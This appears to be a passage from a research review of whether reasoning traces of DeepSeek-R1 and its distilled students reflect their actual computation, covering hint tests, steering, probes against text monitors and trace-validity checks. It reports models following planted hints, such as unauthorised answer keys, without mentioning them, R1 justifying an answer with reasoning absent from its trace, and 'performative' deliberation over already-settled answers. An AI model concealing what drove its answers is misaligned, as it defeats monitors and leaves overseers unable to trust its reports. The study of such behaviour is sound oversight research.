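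The steering results are better evidence that the student's answer does not always depend on its written reasoning. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from low-scoring to high-scoring steps and added it to a faulty step that had not been affecting Qwen-7B's answer. At the best layer, this made the student follow the error and get the answer wrong in 55% of AMC cases, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same length. Steering worked best at layers 15 to 22, nearly the same range as this student's reasoning-focus heads.

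Multiplying the attention to the faulty step by 100 changed only 6% of the answers, so in this student, more attention to a step is not enough to make it affect the answer. In the Llama model that Zhao and colleagues tested, the order was reversed, with attention changing 25% of the answers and the steering direction changing 18%.

### How a trace can matter when most of its sentences don't

Much of the puzzle comes from how the measures are calculated. Suppose a student model solves a problem 94% of the time when it writes a trace and 78% of the time when it doesn't, roughly Llama-8B's averages on MATH-500. Its chance of success is already 94% just before the first sentence, because it is about to write a trace. In a trace that ends correctly, the chance rises to 100%, so the advantages of all its sentences add up to 6 percentage points. This sum doesn't include the 16-point gain from writing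 a trace.

Du and colleagues found that the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on. Every continuation used to calculate the 61% figure contains a full stretch of reasoning, so the result shows that the reasoning reliably works. It does not establish their inference that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. Forcing an answer at the first step would show whether the model could do without the reasoning.

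Redundancy also makes each reasoning step look less important when steps are removed one at a time. Suppose a trace has ten independent chances to detect a mistake, each with a 30% probability of success. The student detects the mistake with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. Removing any one chance lowers this only to 96%, although removing all ten leaves the mistake in place. The R1 students often propose the same answer several times, which probably creates a lot of this redundancy.

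Other steps are necessary but predictable. Once the student has written that it will convert 66666 to decimal, it will do the multiplications, and if someone deletes one, it will usually write it again. Resampling therefore attributes the answer to the decision to convert, although the student couldn't have reached 419,430 without the multiplications.

The shorter traces after the removal of the hesitation features suggest that some text is dispensable. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy on MATH in Nemotron3-Super-120B, a much larger model. However, the model only had to finish from the remaining steps, and high-scoring steps tend to come late, where the trace may already state the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could have found the answer without first writing the deleted steps.

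## Testing whether the visible reasoning reports what the student computed

Nobody can measure a trace's faithfulness directly, because that would require comparing the text with a complete account of what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for a more practical standard, under which a trace must reflect the model's reasoning well enough to support responsible use. They argue that nobody should assume a trace meets it without further checks.

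Researchers have several indirect checks, but they have mostly applied them to models other than the R1 students. Those results may not hold for the students, because there is a particular reason to doubt what a student writes about itself.

### The argument from imitation

Fine-tuning makes the student assign higher probability to the teacher's next token. The teacher's text describes, at best, how the teacher solved the problem. The student is a different network (the 7B student has about 1% of R1's parameters) and may solve the same problem in another way. Training never compares the text with the student's activations, so it does not select for traces that describe the student's own computation.

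The claim about training is true, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the student assigns to the teacher's tokens. But much of the argument also applies to R1, whose reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, not accurate self-description. R1's habits survived because they accompanied correct answers, whereas the student copies them whether or not they help it.

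Students clearly copy style. The student that Hu, Lu and colleagues trained picked up R1's hesitation words, but it used about as much mathematical vocabulary as an RL-trained model from the same base. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) attributes a piece of a student's output to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the student did before distillation. Such pieces also appear in the student's output on new problems, where they correlate with correct answers, so the student does not copy only style.

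The argument is weak where it infers that the student's visible reasoning probably doesn't report what it computed because training did not select for that. Predicting the teacher's text sometimes requires doing what the text describes. To predict "24" after "8 × 3 =", the student has to multiply or recall the product, but it can predict "I'm not sure about this" just by knowing where R1 tends to write such things. The argument therefore gives more reason to distrust a student's statements about its doubts and reasons than its stated calculations.

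One can also reply to the whole argument that a sentence, once written, is input to every later step, wherever the student learned to write it. In the invented trace about 6 and 8, the student could be purely imitating when it writes that they share a factor of 2, and still use that sentence to find 24. The activation patching and resampling results support this reply, but the trace may still omit something that mattered more.

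### Planting a hint

Hint tests look for such omissions. A model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch. A judge then checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge it.

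Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave this test to twelve open-weight reasoning models. The questions were 300 from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The main results cover five hints:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- the answer that an automated grader expected
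- an answer key from unauthorised access to a database

These changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases.

The table gives two rates for each model. For the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. For the second, a pipeline searched each trace for telltale phrases and, if it found none, sent the trace to a panel of three language models.

| Model | Training | Claude's rate (%) | Pipeline's rate (%) |
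| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | RL | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | RL | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | RL and fine-tuning | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | RL | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | RL | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | RL | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | RL and fine-tuning | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | RL and fine-tuning | 60.9 | 67.4 |
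| OLMo-3-7B-Think | RL and fine-tuning | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | RL | 39.7 | 37.1 |

These models include R1 but none of its students. Four had supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, but Young doesn't list whether another model wrote their training text. Those four average 65% by Claude's judgement and the other eight average 70%, but this difference is small compared with the spread within each group. The experiment therefore can't show whether imitation makes traces less faithful.

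Traces acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. By Claude's judgement, they acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 36% of cases, the professor in 54%, the grader in 78% and the unauthorised key in 79%. Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some of the switches may be due to chance. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing.

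The second study from March 2026, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords separately in the trace and in the answer. For the 10,506 answers that followed a hint, keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The trace is therefore far more informative than the final answer, although the keywords include everyday words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain without referring to the hint. The answers are also often a single letter, which leaves no room to acknowledge the hint.

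R1 carried the acknowledgement into its answer more often than most of the models, and the keyword appeared only in the trace in just 23.7% of its cases. It failed in a worse way than omission on a question about diabetic patients, where the hint favoured an option that R1's trace had found less plausible. R1 chose that option anyway, and its answer justified the choice with a mechanism involving dilute urine that appears nowhere in the trace.

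### Why the rates for one model differ

Published rates at which R1 mentions the hint range from 25% to 95%. The lowest comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), where the hint was a black square beside one of the options. The square had marked the right answer in every example question shown beforehand. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported 39% in 2025 with a range of hints. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which makes them easier to mention, and the version of R1 may also have changed between the two studies.

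The measured faithfulness rate also depends on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three methods applied to the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates of 69.7% when Claude was the judge, 82.6% for the pipeline and 74.4% for the phrase search alone. The last figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The models' ranking also changes with the judge, and Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the pipeline but seventh by Claude.

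Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgement. A trace might note that a professor favours B and then argue for B on other grounds. A phrase search would find the mention of the professor and count the trace as faithful, but a judge who asks whether the argument relied on the professor's opinion may not. For the professor hint, the pipeline alone counted 883 traces as faithful, and Claude alone counted 2. This hint accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap between the two methods.

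Both standards are valid, but for different purposes. A passing mention of the hint may be enough to raise suspicion in someone monitoring a model. It is weak evidence of faithfulness, though, since the trace could include the hint and still be wrong about how much it mattered. Claude's stricter standard is also limited, because Claude sees only the text and has to infer what the answer relied on.

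All hint tests check only for a single influence that the researcher planted, so a trace that mentions it could still leave out everything else that shaped the answer.

### Hints that work through the trace

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Its experiments use three small instruction-tuned models and, less often, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, none of which is an R1 student. The standard test flagged at least 80% of the small models' traces as unfaithful, but the judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

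Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one of $k$ traces mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this reached about 90% for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$. They take the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But if each trace mentions the hint with probability $p$, the measure equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, which rises with $k$ for any $p$ above zero. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach

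$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A reader who sees one trace would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

Their stronger evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it. With the hint added, these become $x_h$ and $c_h$. If $p$ is now the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

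Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model gets the plain question and the trace it wrote without the hint. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping that trace raises the probability to 25%. Keeping the plain question but substituting the trace the model wrote under the hint raises it to 60%. The hint's direct effect is 15 points, and its indirect effect through the trace is 50. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the trace, even though the trace never mentions the hint.

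With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three tasks. The results for Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model of the five, were less consistent, and its indirect effect was negative with the metadata hint. Traces that omit a hint can therefore still help produce the answer, but they aren't good explanations, because a reader would not learn why the argument went the way it did.

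Macar and colleagues measured the indirect route sentence by sentence in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an R1 student. They ran each MMLU question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the student the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

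The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", a slight bias in many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. But part of the rise would occur even without a hint, because every trace they picked ends in the hinted answer, so longer portions of it would favour that answer anyway. Traces from unhinted runs that reached the same wrong answer would make a good control. Another of their results avoids this problem because it covers all the traces. "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the student had a hint, so an influence that a trace doesn't mention can still change how often the student hesitates.

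The researchers selected traces that omit the hint, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this student omits it. In an exploratory test of the 1.5B student, it was fairly rare for a suggested answer to sway the student without the student mentioning it, but the test was too small to give a useful rate.

### Reading the answer before the trace states it

A trace can also mislead by presenting a settled question as open. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this performative reasoning and looks for it with three methods, each of which predicts a model's final choice among four options from part of its trace. A probe reads the activations and learns which token positions to weight most. Forced answering makes the model choose immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and reports which answer the model has settled on, if any. When the probe predicts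 the final choice correctly well before the monitor does, the model apparently already has the answer available but has not revealed it in the text.

The main experiments used the 671-billion-parameter R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, neither of which is a student. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering could often predict the final choice from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For R1, the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, where 0 means equally fast. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA ones is much weaker in that model.

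One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

A probe may be able to predict R1's final answer before R1 has settled on it. R1 gets about 90% of MMLU questions right, so a probe that detected only which option R1's knowledge favours would predict the final choice about 90% of the time, even if R1 could still switch to another option. R1 has less such knowledge on hard questions, so this probe would produce the same contrast between easy and hard questions. Showing that the rest of the trace is a performance would require changing it and finding that the answer stays the same.

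Boppana and colleagues also tested four R1 students (1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B), but only on MMLU, because GPQA was too hard for the smaller ones. In the 7B, 14B and 32B students, the probe's accuracy stayed fairly flat until it rose late in the trace. In the 1.5B student, it began near chance and rose sharply in the second half. The gap between probe and monitor was narrower in the smaller models, particularly in the first half of the trace, although the monitor's accuracy caught up with the probe's faster for R1 than for the students.

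The researchers attribute the trend to model size, but R1 differs from the four students in training as well as size, and the 7B, 14B and 32B students hardly differ from one another. If imitation had left the students with traces that play no part in reaching the answer, their answers should be readable at least as early as the teacher's, but on these questions they became readable later. This evidence would be weaker if the probes work less well on the students, as they may, because a probe that fails early in the trace gives the same result as a student that hasn't yet computed its answer.

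The researchers also tested whether re-checking in R1 itself reflects doubt. On MMLU, they compared the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the rest. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. They conclude that such steps are genuine when they appear. The difference suggests some connection between these steps and doubt, but the confident traces still contain them at nearly half the rate of the others, and by the paper's definition those steps are performative. The timing was also inconsistent. Reconsiderations followed shifts in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before the shifts.

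### Comparing internal states with the text

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow the whole trace instead of waiting for its answer. Their October 2026 method, VERITAS, reads each activation with a Jacobian lens:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the last layer's activations at that position and later ones. The method produces a set of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the method would be the ordinary logit lens.

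The researchers divided each trace into five stages and found the words that best separated faithful from unfaithful traces at each layer and stage. A simple classifier then used how strongly these words appeared and how they changed along the trace. It averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy over five datasets with one model and 73.7% with another, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best alternative methods. Balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful traces equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. On one dataset, the researchers also compared the internal readings with the words of the trace and found that the two changed more similarly in faithful traces, especially near the end.

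However, most of the activations don't come from the models that wrote the traces. Wang and colleagues took traces from a range of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Activations from a model processing someone else's trace can't reveal what the original model computed but left out. The classifier must mostly be detecting properties of the text that correlate with unfaithfulness, such as an argument that drifts from the question. This can still help flag suspicious traces, but it doesn't test whether a trace matches the computation that produced it.

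For the R1 students, the informative test would use the student's own activations while it writes its own trace. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* includes four R1 students, but its reported rates combine results on traces written by R1 and Qwen3-32B, so they measure how a student uses another model's text. The study also includes Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, the 32B student after further reinforcement learning, so the student can be compared before and after that training.

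### Whether students keep the teacher's sense of difficulty

Students that copy the look of reasoning without the judgement behind it may write long traces on the wrong problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with all six R1 students in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (The title uses Chinese idioms for blind imitation and for a student who surpasses the teacher.) For arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems, they correlated the logarithm of each model's reasoning length with the logarithm of the time people had needed in earlier studies.

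The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for the students, and 0.53 for instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families as the students. The students matched human difficulty less well than the instruction-tuned models even though they were more accurate (90.0% compared with 85.7%). The researchers describe this as students losing an ability that they had before distillation. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the only comparison model that is also a student's base model, so the other students may never have had this ability.

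Hu, Peng and colleagues explain the result with a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which students multiply the length of their earlier responses by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. This can't explain the lower correlation. If every length $C$ grew by the same factor, then

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C,$$

and adding a constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The fall to 0.34 means that the students' lengths vary from problem to problem in ways that a fixed factor doesn't capture. The factor itself comes from average tokens per correct answer, which can't show how a student treats individual problems.

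Students write longer traces on harder MATH problems, so they don't ignore difficulty altogether. One reason the match is weaker here could be that they re-check more on easy problems, where the necessary reasoning is short.

The study therefore supports the claim that imitation passes on the teacher's style better than how the teacher allocates effort. It provides less evidence about faithfulness, because a model could allocate its effort very differently from people and still report accurately what it did.

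### Right answers from invalid traces

Another approach uses problems where a program can check every step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems about nested quantities, such as the number of organs in each animal in each habitat. A program generated the training traces, so these models are not students. The checker verifies that the trace defines the quantities each step should use before that step, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question.

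The models were trained on problems of up to 15 operations, where correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities.

Some of the correct answers that follow invalid traces are probably luck. All answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would score about 15%. If nearly every wrong answer also had an invalid trace, invalid traces led to the right answer about 30% of the time, twice the rate for always answering 0. Other trace errors may be harmless, because the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity has the same value as the right one.

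The researchers also deliberately trained models on flawed traces. One model learned from traces that belonged to other problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems correctly within the range of its training, including nearly all those with up to four operations. At 15 operations, its accuracy was only 20%. This model evidently solved short problems without using what it wrote, and it failed when problems were too long to solve that way. Another model learned from traces in which 10% of the words were out of order. It did as well as the model trained on clean traces, even on the hardest problems, although none of its traces passed the checker. Such traces may still contain most of the useful information. When 30% of the words were out of order, accuracy on the hardest problems fell to 27.8%.

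Puduppully and colleagues say that they don't measure faithfulness. An invalid trace could accurately record a bad method that happened to work. Their results undermine the common shortcut of taking a correct answer as a sign that the reasoning above it produced it. This shortcut is riskiest on unfamiliar problems, where correct answers and valid traces did not reliably occur together.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models still benefited from a teacher's explanations when the words were shuffled or when the explanation came after the answer. An explanation that follows the answer can't help to compute it, so the benefit in that case must come from training on the text rather than from writing it. The paper also compares a medical student model before and after distillation. Hedging within a trace partly indicated which steps were reliable,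 but it did not reflect how distillation had changed the steps' overall reliability. The argument from imitation predicts this kind of failure for expressed uncertainty.

A small exploratory experiment produced a similar separation in an R1 student. A researcher fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on grade-school problems from GSM8K, each paired with its correct answer and with irrelevant reasoning written by GPT-4. The student learned to write traces that made little or no progress on the problem but kept almost all of its accuracy. However, the problems were easy, and the student could still work through them in the answer section after the trace. On inputs very different from its training data, it often went back to its normal reasoning.
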